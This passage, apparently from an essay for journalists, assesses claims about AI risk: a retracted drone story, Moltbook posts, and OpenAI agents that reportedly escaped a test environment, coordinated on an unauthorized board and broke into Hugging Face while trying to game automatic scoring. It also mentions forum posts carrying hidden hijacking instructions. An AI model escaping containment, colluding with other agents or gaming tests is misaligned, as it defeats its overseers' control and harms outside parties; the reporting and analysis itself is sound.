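In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a London conference. He said an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy enemy missile sites, but a human operator had the final say over each attack. When the operator refused permission, he said, the drone killed the operator.

The Royal Aeronautical Society, which held the conference, published a summary of the talk, and a screenshot of the summary spread on Twitter. PC Gamer treated the test as real and suggested that a "Skynet-style" apocalypse, a reference to the hostile machine in the *Terminator* films, might be more plausible than some people had thought.

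On 2 June the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. He had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military, and the Air Force had never run it. A spokesperson told The War Zone the same. Jalopnik, one outlet that had repeated the story, published a correction titled *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*.

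The reporters' mistake is understandable, because the speaker was a senior officer in a relevant job and a respectable professional body had published his account. But all the articles relied on one man's talk. No reporter had the date of the test, the name of the software or a second witness, and asking the Air Force for any of these would have revealed that there was no test. Even in the original account, nobody died, because the operator was also simulated.

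Hamilton argued that a system rewarded for hitting targets may treat the person supervising it as an obstacle, a concern many safety researchers take seriously. The correction doesn't weaken that argument, but it removes the only evidence that a military system had behaved this way.

### Moltbook

The secret-language story returned in early 2026. On 28 January the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where AI agents were supposed to do all the posting while people watched. Within days, screenshots circulated of agents discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and asking for private channels that humans couldn't read. Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", the point at which AI could surpass human intelligence. Kahn quotes a normally sober science website, which reported in a headline that the network was threatening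 a "total purge" of humanity.

Moltbook had no way to tell whether an agent or a person had written a post. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) reported that the security firm Wiz had found about 17,000 people behind the site's 1.5 million agents. In the AP story *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* (Huamani, 2026), Gal Nagli of Wiz said he had told his own agent to register a million users. If so, his security testing accounted for most of the site's reported agents.

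Harlan Stewart works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI. Field (2026) reported in *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* that he traced the three most popular screenshots about secret communication between AI agents. Two came from agents whose owners were marketing messaging apps for AI, and the third showed a post that didn't exist. Stewart told Field that he considers scheming by AI a real problem. The screenshots would have supported that view, so his debunking is more credible than a skeptic's would have been.

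Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the agents' behavior the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently. *MIT Technology Review* found that a human had written a post he shared, according to Business Today (2026). Karpathy later called the site a "dumpster fire".

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to measure how much of the site's activity people were directing. Agents normally became active at regular intervals of four hours or more, so Li scored how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4 and 4 hours score zero, while gaps of 1, 1 and 10 hours score just above 1. Li took scores above 1 as a sign of human prompting and considered scores below 0.5 autonomous. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 54.8% scored above 1 and 15.3% scored below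 0.5. None of the six viral phenomena in the study began with a clearly autonomous agent.

This is good evidence against the headlines, but it doesn't prove that people wrote the posts. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's computer crashes, and Li found no relationship between when an account posted and how promotional its posts were. The method's main support comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to log their agents back in. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours after the shutdown, compared with 36.9% overall. That suggests their owners were paying close attention, but they may not have dictated anything.

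In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) attributed more to the agents themselves, concluding that the agents had developed religion and governance spontaneously. But the study also found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment. Even if the agents wrote everything themselves, reports of a plot against humanity were based on unusual posts.

The posts that agents did write also have an ordinary explanation. The agents had learned from Reddit threads and science fiction, so when asked to post on a forum for robots, they tended to write something that resembled both. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers behind the Facebook experiment, told Kahn that the agents' training data probably included the 2017 coverage as well, and called the result "an echo of an echo of an echo".

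Corrections came quickly, but headlines didn't always reflect them. Fortune had published both the Wiz findings and Kahn's article by 3 February. Three days later it ran the AP story under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans", although a section of the text explained that experts thought the panic was premature.

The alarm also drew attention away from real security risks. Wiz had found an exposed database with private messages and 35,000 email addresses, and another analysis found that 2.6% of posts contained hidden instructions that could hijack an agent reading them. Some agents had access to their owners' files.

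Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook* suggests sorting such posts by whether they have real causes and effects. If an agent complains that its owner is making it work on a cryptocurrency site, a reporter can ask the owner whether the site exists. The reporter can also ask whether any agent has set up a secret channel, and who has used it.

### The Zizians

The Zizians, a group named after a blogger called Ziz, became national news in the United States in early 2025. Authorities linked them to six deaths in California, Pennsylvania and Vermont, including that of a Border Patrol agent. The violence was real, but it was hard to decide what it had to do with AI. Several members had spent time among the rationalists, a San Francisco Bay Area community that is devoted to clear thinking and includes many people who worry about AI. MIRI has close ties to that community.

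It was therefore easy to present the killings as a result of fear of AI. The headline of a long *Guardian* article began with "They wanted to save us from a dark AI future" and ended with the death toll. The connection was real, but a reader might conclude that people who worry about AI are dangerous. That worry can't explain the killings on its own, because a great many people share it and hardly any of them have hurt anyone.

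More careful reports explained the connection. The AP wrote that the group's goals were unclear and that its online writings also dealt with radical veganism and gender identity. Reporters also described how police arrested Ziz and three others in 2019 during a protest at a retreat held by the Center for Applied Rationality, an organization close to MIRI. The group had turned against these organizations years before most of the country heard of it, so a report that mentions only their shared interest in AI wrongly suggests that they were allies.

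### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system had broken into its servers. The company did not yet know which model was responsible. Five days later OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models were responsible, and that the break-in happened during an internal test of their hacking abilities for which it had relaxed some of the usual safeguards.

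OpenAI's account of its models escaping a testing environment and breaching Hugging Face sounds at least as far-fetched as anything on Moltbook. The New York Times report, which ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI says two of its models went rogue* (2026), mentioned the incident's "science-fiction potential". Most outlets sensibly attributed the story to the company, as in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI models escaped testing environment* (2026) and CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) also included the important detail that such systems are more capable of hacking when developers remove their safeguards.

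Reporters could confirm from separate sources that the test existed and that the break-in had happened. This mattered because OpenAI's admission also advertised how powerful its models were, so a reporter might have wondered whether the company was boasting. Hugging Face had described the attack before OpenAI was publicly connected to it, and had its own logs. The developer Simon Willison set out the public documents in order, starting with a paper of 11 May that described the test.

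The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published in August. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 joined the attack. In some transcripts, agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task.

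The investigators also used these records to correct OpenAI's July report that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. They concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to figure out how the automatic scoring worked.

METR disclosed the limits of its investigation. OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential information. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to read it, though the agents were often unreliable. They also acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had affected some drafting decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

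Writers can exaggerate even a well-documented story. The Axios summary, *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026), had a headline sensational enough for a story about Moltbook. *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026) retold METR's report and OpenAI's own as the history of "three consecutive secret AI civilizations". Patel's article is a useful plain-English guide, but "civilization" overstates what the programs did, which was to share tips on how to cheat in a test.

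Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, posted that the agents had "kamikaze" members. METR had described agents that took part in risky experiments to benefit the group, but the agents risked only failing their own task.

The journalist Eoin Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, objected to this kind of language and thought reporters had accepted the industry's account uncritically. He was right that METR had not examined OpenAI's safeguards, so its report can't show how much the people who set up the test are to blame. But he went too far in saying that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". OpenAI had earlier trained a model to collaborate with other agents, according to Patel, but in this test it had meant to keep them apart. To be accurate, reporters need to explain both that people contained the agents poorly and that the agents attacked without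 being instructed to.

### Strangeness and evidence

An editor who heard about all these AI systems in June 2026, before the break-in, would probably have found the last one the hardest to believe.

| Story | Strangest part | Did it happen? | What others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Chatbots developed a private shorthand | Yes | The researchers' paper |
| LaMDA | A chatbot felt fear | No good evidence | Transcripts, which can't show feelings |
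| Drone | A simulated drone killed its operator | No | Nothing, as there was no test |
| Moltbook | Agents plotted against humanity | No good evidence | Posts of uncertain authorship |
| Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents jointly attacked a company | Yes | Accounts from both companies and an outside investigation |

An editor who rejected every strange claim would have avoided the drone story but also missed the break-in. The rule would not have worked for the Facebook story either, because the strange part was true and the story was wrong about an ordinary detail, why some researchers changed their settings.

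Most bizarre claims are false, so an editor with an hour until deadline is right to want more evidence for one. But how bizarre a claim sounds depends on what the editor has heard before. Since July 2026, a story about AI agents secretly working together no longer sounds absurd, so an invented one may now get past editors more easily.

Asking for a record is a better test, but the record has to address the point in dispute. Lemoine's transcripts showed what LaMDA had written, which nobody doubted, but the dispute was over whether it was sentient. It also helps if someone other than the person making the claim has a copy. The Moltbook screenshots failed this test when Stewart looked for the originals. Hugging Face had evidence of a break-in that did not depend on OpenAI's confession.

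Sometimes the record is incomplete when a story breaks. Between 16 and 21 July, a reporter could accurately write that an autonomous system had broken into Hugging Face and that the company did not know which model was behind it. Hugging Face had acknowledged this in its announcement, so reporters only had to avoid guessing which model it was.

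## Claims that the warnings are a conspiracy, a cult or a sales pitch

Some critics say that the people who warn about AI risk are deluded, belong to a cult or have something to sell. If such charges were enough to discredit the warnings, an editor could treat the warnings as fringe claims without judging any argument about AI. The critics include a technology journalist, a former insider, writers on the left and the president of the United States, and some of their charges contradict each other.

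### AGI as a conspiracy theory

Will Douglas Heaven (2025) drew several parallels between conspiracy theories and belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do more or less anything a human brain can. His article, *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, appeared in an MIT Technology Review series on conspiracy thinking. He applied the comparison to the promise that AGI will cure disease and bring abundance as well as to the fear that it will kill everyone.

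| Parallel | Heaven's example | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| The idea moved from the fringe to the powerful | Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, recalled that talking about it in the early 2000s put you on the "lunatic fringe" | Poorly. Geologists once scorned continental drift |
| Nobody can disprove it | Experts don't agree on what AGI is | Well for loose talk, but not for forecasts with a definition and a date |
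| Believers explain away failed predictions | When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in 2025, they postponed AGI | Partly. Good forecasters also revise their dates, though not endlessly |
| Believers see a truth that others miss | Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, wrote a manifesto called "Situational Awareness" | Poorly. He published his reasons, all 165 pages of them |
| A great event will save or destroy us | Many people expect AI to improve itself in a sudden "intelligence explosion" | Yes, but a familiar plot can still come true |

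This list doesn't include a secret plot, which Heaven discussed only at the end of the article. There he conceded that believers in AGI don't accuse any hidden group of holding it back. He then asked whether the "shadowy puppet masters" might be the heads of the technology companies, who profit most from the idea. But these executives pursue that profit in public. When OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia agreed a partnership worth up to $100 billion, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted it on television.

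Heaven knew that the comparison was loose and wrote that AGI was "not exactly" a conspiracy. The Genetic Literacy Project republished part of the article as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), under a headline that called this fear "just another conspiracy theory". The new headline dropped the hedge and narrowed the target from everyone who believes in AGI to those who fear it.

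Apart from the conspiracy claim, Heaven's article complains that people oversell a vague idea, and much of that complaint is fair. One senior executive at an AI company told the magazine that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, the company couldn't recruit people from the trading firm Jane Street. A reporter who hears that AGI is near can ask what the speaker means by AGI, exactly when it will arrive, and what date the speaker gave last time.

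The article's skepticism about AI progress has aged badly. Heaven wrote it soon after the disappointment over GPT-5, calling a smarter-than-human machine "a dream, unmoored from reality" and raising the possibility that AI would stop getting better. AI has kept improving. By spring 2026 it was completing software tasks almost as long as the median expert had predicted for the end of the year. That July, hundreds of agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman gave up research just after winning a Fields Medal, partly because he no longer saw much future for the kind he enjoyed.

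None of this shows that a superintelligence will kill anyone. But a typical conspiracy theorist has to keep explaining why the evidence hasn't turned up, and over the past year the people who expected AI to stall have had more to explain than the people giving the warnings. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks superhuman AI is on track to kill everybody, had already made a similar point when Heaven suggested to him that AGI was an article of faith. He called this "completely backwards" and said the real faith was in AGI never arriving.

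### Where the fear came from

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks reporters have missed an ideology, and in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) asked them to learn the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four movements look forward to technology that transforms human beings or spreads intelligence through space. Rationalists try to think more clearly, effective altruists try to do as much good as possible, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the distant future.

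Torres, who was part of these movements from 2009 to 2019, says they share a vision in which people build a superintelligence, turn themselves into a new "posthuman" species or create one, and colonize the universe. Torres holds that the AI companies began as attempts to achieve this vision and became interested in profit later.

Parts of this history are well documented. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute now called MIRI, is a rationalist and the best-known person predicting human extinction from AI. MIT Technology Review credits him with introducing the investor Peter Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, which Thiel then helped to fund. Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, likewise says that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone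 to speed up AI development. But Torres overstates the case by claiming that every major company in the race emerged directly from the movement, since Meta grew out of a social network.

Even if the whole history were accurate, it would explain why certain people worry about extinction without showing whether they are right to. A member of a temperance society may have learned at a meeting that heavy drinking damages the liver, but we would still check the claim by examining livers.

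Critics who compare the warnings to religion often skip this step. An essay for Just Tech treats the warnings as the latest of many apocalyptic prophecies and concludes that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties". The *Washington Post* article that Price criticized quoted people who thought the claims sounded "closer to a religion than research".

Many prophecies of doom have failed, which is a good reason to ask for evidence when someone makes a new one. But past failures can't show that a new prophecy is false, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Unlike most doomsday prophets, the researchers who warn about AI offer arguments and test results that outsiders can examine.

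Torres also warns that AI could cause human extinction, but for a different reason. Even if the companies succeed in building a superintelligence that follows TESCREAL values, Torres expects humans to die out because posthumans would replace them.

The origin of an idea matters when a reporter counts its supporters, because forty people who learned an argument from the same website are weaker evidence for it than forty who reached it separately. Many engineers at the leading AI companies grew up reading Yudkowsky online, so their views are not fully independent. But the fear has spread well beyond his readers. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, researchers who had hardly discussed the subject gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%.

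*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included the three most cited living AI scientists, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever. The essay comes from MIRI, which has an obvious interest in the matter, but anyone can check the signatures. Hinton and Bengio built their reputations on mainstream neural network research. The charge of cultishness fits Sutskever a little better, since he reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at OpenAI.

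The TESCREAL label is also broad. Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, called it "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". It therefore covers both Yudkowsky, who wants companies to stop building more powerful AI, and the executives racing to build it. A reporter who applies the label to a source tells readers little about what that source wants to happen.

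Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, describes how Thiel hesitated when the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel eventually agreed that it should survive, then said he wanted people to be able to change their whole bodies. Reporters can draw on this exchange when executives promise to protect humanity, by asking whether they would count it as survival if uploaded minds or machines replaced us.

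Torres also has a stake in this debate. In *Humor and Dread*, Torres (2026) described plans to found an anti-TESCREAL institute with a group of academics and activists, and hoped to find money to expand it. This is no more discrediting than MIRI's stake in the opposite view, but an article that mentions one should mention the other.

### Fear as a sales pitch

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, gives a careful version of the argument that warnings sell AI, accepting that the risks may be real. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that AI companies have spent enormous sums and need people to use their products in every part of life. A product that could end civilization must be powerful, he reasons, so anyone who warns about it is also advertising it, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic have a particular reason to look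 powerful, because both are considering trillion-dollar stock market listings.

Others turn this into a claim about motives. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, interprets the insiders' warnings as a way of saying that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The technology critic Paris Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, likewise says that the companies' aim is to enrich themselves. These claims need more evidence than Serazio's does, because a company can benefit from fear without having set out to cause it.

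There is some evidence that AI companies don't mind being associated with the danger. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reported on a commercial about asking "hard questions" about AI. Commercials are meant to attract customers, so Anthropic evidently didn't expect the subject to drive them away. But the ad may have been selling the company's carefulness rather than its product's power, which is a different pitch from the one Serazio describes.

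A sales pitch is supposed to raise share prices, so the stock market offers some evidence against the theory. On 14 September 2026, share prices slipped after Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report, attributed this to the prospect of weaker demand for chips and data centers. However, one morning's trading can't settle the question, and investors were reacting more to a possible slowdown than to the risk of extinction.

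The sales-pitch theory also doesn't easily explain why Jensen Huang calls the risks overblown. His company, Nvidia, sells the chips used for AI, so if talk of doom brings in investment, few people have more to gain from it.

| Person | View of the risk | Possible interest |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Wants slower development | Runs Anthropic, which is considering a listing |
| Jensen Huang | Thinks it is overblown | Runs Nvidia, which sells chips for AI |
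| Jacob Coxon | Fears AI could kill everyone | Gave up Anthropic shares but kept OpenAI shares |
| Jacob Tsimerman | Very worried | Founded an institute to work on the problem |
| Timothy Gowers | Unsure how worried to be | None obvious |

Almost everyone in the table has some interest, so a reporter who ignored all interested parties would have to leave out Huang as well as Amodei. The most useful sources are people whose interests conflict with what they say or don't favor either side. Coxon gave up some of his shares, and Tsimerman left his field just after winning its most famous prize.

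*How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) is a more modest case. Gowers, a mathematician with nothing obvious to sell, had always worried more about climate change. He agreed to advise Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he should be about AI and wanted more people to think about it.

These people could be sincere and still be wrong about AI, and a mathematician has no special knowledge of how a superintelligence would behave. But they make it hard to believe that the industry manufactured the fear, and so does the fear's age. Alan Turing said in a 1951 broadcast that we should expect machines to take control eventually, and Yudkowsky's institute was founded in 2000, long before AI companies were selling chatbots.

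The columnist Natasha Lennard (2026) argues in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that, whatever the executives believe, talk of existential risk is a convenient way to avoid discussing the harm AI does now. She also finds the timing suspicious, because the September warnings came as opposition to data centers and to AI in classrooms was growing.

Amodei explained the timing differently, citing the July attack on Hugging Face and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. A statement can be true even if it is convenient for the person making it. Lennard's argument is a better reason to keep covering data centers than to doubt the warnings. Researchers have run experiments on the separate question of whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

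In *L'IA va tous nous tuer* (2026), the French critic Thibault Prévost called the September coverage a failure of journalism that had greatly pleased the industry. Some of that coverage was poor, but the industry's pleasure doesn't show that it arranged the articles.

Reporters can apply the sales-pitch argument in every story about a company's warning by stating what the speaker stands to gain. They can also distinguish the danger being described from any boast about the technology. Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months a swarm of AI agents might be capable of taking over the entire internet, which is alarming but also a striking claim about what his industry will soon be able to make. A reporter can ask for the test results behind the claim and later check whether Anthropic slowed its own work.

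### *Nature*'s charge of fearmongering

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* criticized the warnings on different grounds. It urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" and compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand.

Price replied with an argument, borrowed from the philosopher Heather Douglas, about how much harm different mistakes do. Emergency rooms check many patients who turn out to be fine, because missing a heart attack may kill someone. Criminal courts let some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Wrongly ignoring a danger to all of humanity would be worse than missing a heart attack or convicting an innocent person. Price therefore puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to set the concern aside, and thinks *Nature*'s editors can't have had the expertise to meet it.

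A newspaper can take the warnings seriously without presenting disaster as likely, just as a doctor examines everyone with chest pain without telling them all that they are having a heart attack.

A calculation by Gowers shows both the strength and the weakness of Price's reasoning. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation, or 0.1% of the world's population. This is correct if the probability falls by 0.1 percentage points, say from 5% to 4.9%. If they removed only a thousandth of a 5% risk, the figure would be about 400,000. Either number would justify a great deal of effort, but nobody has shown that mathematicians can achieve either reduction. False alarms also do harm, for example by delaying useful medical research.

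Price rejects the choice between present and future risks because governments have to deal with both, and decisions made now can limit what is possible later. This seems right, and it preserves the most valuable part of the editorial, since the case for acting on bias or fraud doesn't depend on extinction being impossible.

The editors' claim that talk of doom weakens the case for regulation looks less convincing after September 2026. Amodei, Altman and Elon Musk all combined their warnings with calls for more government oversight, and the president dismissed the danger and rejected the oversight. A skeptic may suspect the companies want rules they can shape to suit themselves. Reporters can investigate this by comparing what executives ask for in essays with what their lobbyists ask for in private.

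### Hoaxes, psyops and the Antichrist

On 14 September, President Donald Trump posted that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centers pleased only China. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump had already called other things hoaxes, including the Russia investigation, climate change and the Epstein files. Basu also reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop", or psychological operation, linked to the coming elections and to competition from open-source AI.

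Unlike Heaven's comparison, these accusations describe a plot. A hoax needs people who spread a story they know is false, but the break-in at Hugging Face did happen, and there is good evidence that those giving the warnings believe them. Hundreds of researchers said in an anonymous 2023 survey, where they had no audience to impress, that extinction was a real possibility.

Trump did ask one reasonable question, which was when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". AI executives may be doing so because they are frightened, or because they expect the rules to hurt their rivals more. But if the rules really would ruin them, the warnings are a poor sales pitch, so Trump's objection and the one in *Jacobin* can't both be right about the same executives.

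Like Trump's allies, Torres (2026) saw signs of coordination. *AI Safety, Explained* describes an apparent "coordinated effort" by TESCREAL supporters to publicize Coxon's resignation. Coxon probably did plan his announcement, as charities and companies routinely do. Evidence that someone had paid his colleagues to agree with him would be much more newsworthy.

The funding of the supposed network is worth investigating for the same reason that company interests are. Some of it is already public, including grants to AI Impacts from funders who support work on existential risk. A reporter can trace such money through grant records and should do the same for groups that oppose regulation. But a grant alone doesn't show that the funder dictated the results.

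Newsrooms can't ignore a president who calls a danger a hoax, because that belief affects policy. They can put the word in quotation marks, as ABC News did, and say in the same paragraph what evidence exists. The AFP report in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) said that Trump had dismissed climate warnings "in the face of scientific evidence". A reporter couldn't use that phrase about warnings of extinction from AI, because the evidence there is far less settled. The reporter could accurately write that experts disagree about the size of the risk and that nobody has produced evidence of a hoax. Huang's view that the danger is overblown belongs in that debate, since it doesn't accuse anyone of lying.

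Thiel made another political accusation in private lectures in San Francisco in 2025. He suggested that a modern Antichrist might win power by promising to save people from catastrophes such as runaway AI, and named Yudkowsky as an example of the type. Thiel had been an early donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but in late 2023 he reportedly warned Altman over dinner that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company".

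Evidence can't settle whether someone resembles the Antichrist, so a reporter can treat that part as theology. But Thiel's underlying worry is that people who are frightened enough may accept a world government with dangerous powers, and one can share that worry without believing in the Antichrist. Heaven reports that Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares want an international ban on building such AI, enforced even at the risk of nuclear retaliation. Reporters can fairly ask anyone who proposes such a ban who would enforce it and who could stop the enforcers.

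## Experiments on people who read AI risk news

Lennard and the editors of *Nature* think that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Researchers can test this claim, known as the distraction hypothesis, by checking whether people who have just read about extinction are less concerned about bias, fraud and job losses than people who haven't.

### Testing the distraction hypothesis

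*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Study 1, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

Each study had four groups. Three read five headlines with their opening lines: one group read about AI's existential risks, one about its immediate risks and one about its benefits. The control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in how dramatic they were.

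Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on up to three measures, which were capability (whether AI could cause the outcome), likelihood (whether it would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). Study 1 measured only capability, with a question about whether AI "will cause or be capable of causing" each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi realized that this question mixed several things and separated them in the later studies.

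The table shows how much the existential-risk headlines changed the average rating, with the adjusted P value in brackets.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability, existential risks | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
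| Capability, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact, immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

These numbers are regression coefficients, which here are differences between group averages. We would see a coefficient of 0.28 on a five-point scale if 28 of every 100 readers moved up one point, say from 3 to 4, and the other 72 didn't move. That is a real change, but most people's answers stayed roughly the same after five alarming headlines.

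A P value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing 69 false hypotheses should produce three or four values below 0.05 by chance. They therefore also calculated P values adjusted upward for the number of tests. In Study 2, for example, the existential-risk headlines seemed to make immediate harms look more likely, with a P value of 0.03. The adjusted value was 0.37, so the result could easily be due to chance.

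In Study 2, the perceived impact of immediate harms fell by 0.42, the result most favorable to the distraction hypothesis, but in Study 3, which had more participants, it rose slightly. The fall in Study 2 is the largest change in the table, though its adjusted P value narrowly misses the significance threshold. Such a fall is plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of the world.

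Study 3's P value implies that its result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. This rules out a fall as large as the one in Study 2, but not a small one. The title's flat denial of any distraction is therefore slightly too strong. The text makes the more careful claim that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

In Study 3, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of both about the same, which is surprising because an existential harm would be a catastrophe for all of humanity. Perhaps people find it hard to rate the impact of something they don't expect to happen.

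The 19 outcomes Hoes and Gilardi measured include two that are relevant to fringe claims, belief in conspiracies and belief in falsehoods unrelated to AI. These might show whether alarming headlines make readers more credulous in general. They report no results for either in the article, but the data are public, so another researcher could analyze them.

The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes announcing it with the phrase "sci-fi doom". Its author thought the phrase showed that any bias she had was against the warnings, which makes the result more credible. In a University of Zurich statement, Hoes said that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present problems.

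The word "automatically" is apt because the experiments tested only one way that distraction could happen. Even if readers can worry about both kinds of risk at once, the two could still compete for front-page space and regulators' staff. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* examines another version of the argument, in which talk of extinction leads politicians to write laws about future AI instead of present AI. It cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that policymakers were not ignoring current harms, and concludes that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. This is some evidence against the political version, but concern about both kinds of risk could grow even if one was slowing the growth of the other.

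### Tests with real articles and videos

Hoes and Gilardi used rewritten headlines, but the Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise public awareness of such risks, tested real news items in April 2023. It divided 350 Americans into seven groups of 50, and each group read or watched one item. Before and after, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated the probability that AI would do so, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

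All seven items raised the average estimate of the probability of extinction and the average level of concern. Eliezer Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, which called for shutting down AI development, raised the estimate by 11 percentage points, the most of any item. A CNN interview with Stuart Russell raised it by about 9 points. An item from *The Economist* led 52% of its audience to add AI to their list of possible causes or move it higher, the largest share for any item, compared with around 30% for the two Fox News items.

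The observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80% of participants had some trust in *The Economist*, CNN, CNBC or *Time*, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But the items differed in much more than their publisher. The Fox video showed the White House responding to concerns about AI, while the CNN item was an expert explaining why AI experiments had to pause. The Fox video also raised the average probability about as much as *The Economist* did. To isolate the effect of trust, a researcher would have to show people the same article under different logos.

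The small groups also make the rankings unreliable. *The Economist*'s 52% was 26 people, and the 48% that several other items achieved was 24.

A more serious problem is that the observatory had no control group. Only about 12% of participants mentioned AI when they first listed possible causes of extinction. They then saw an item about the dangers of AI and answered the same question again, and they could easily have guessed which answer interested the researchers. This influence, which psychologists call a demand effect, may account for some of the increase in mentions of AI, but without a control group we can't tell how much.

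A newer study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), has some of the same weaknesses. In it, 97 Americans read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published texts on catastrophic risks. Afterwards they had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The data on society were about 147,000 times more probable if the packet had changed people's views than if it hadn't. This ratio, called a Bayes factor, was about 37 for safety testing.

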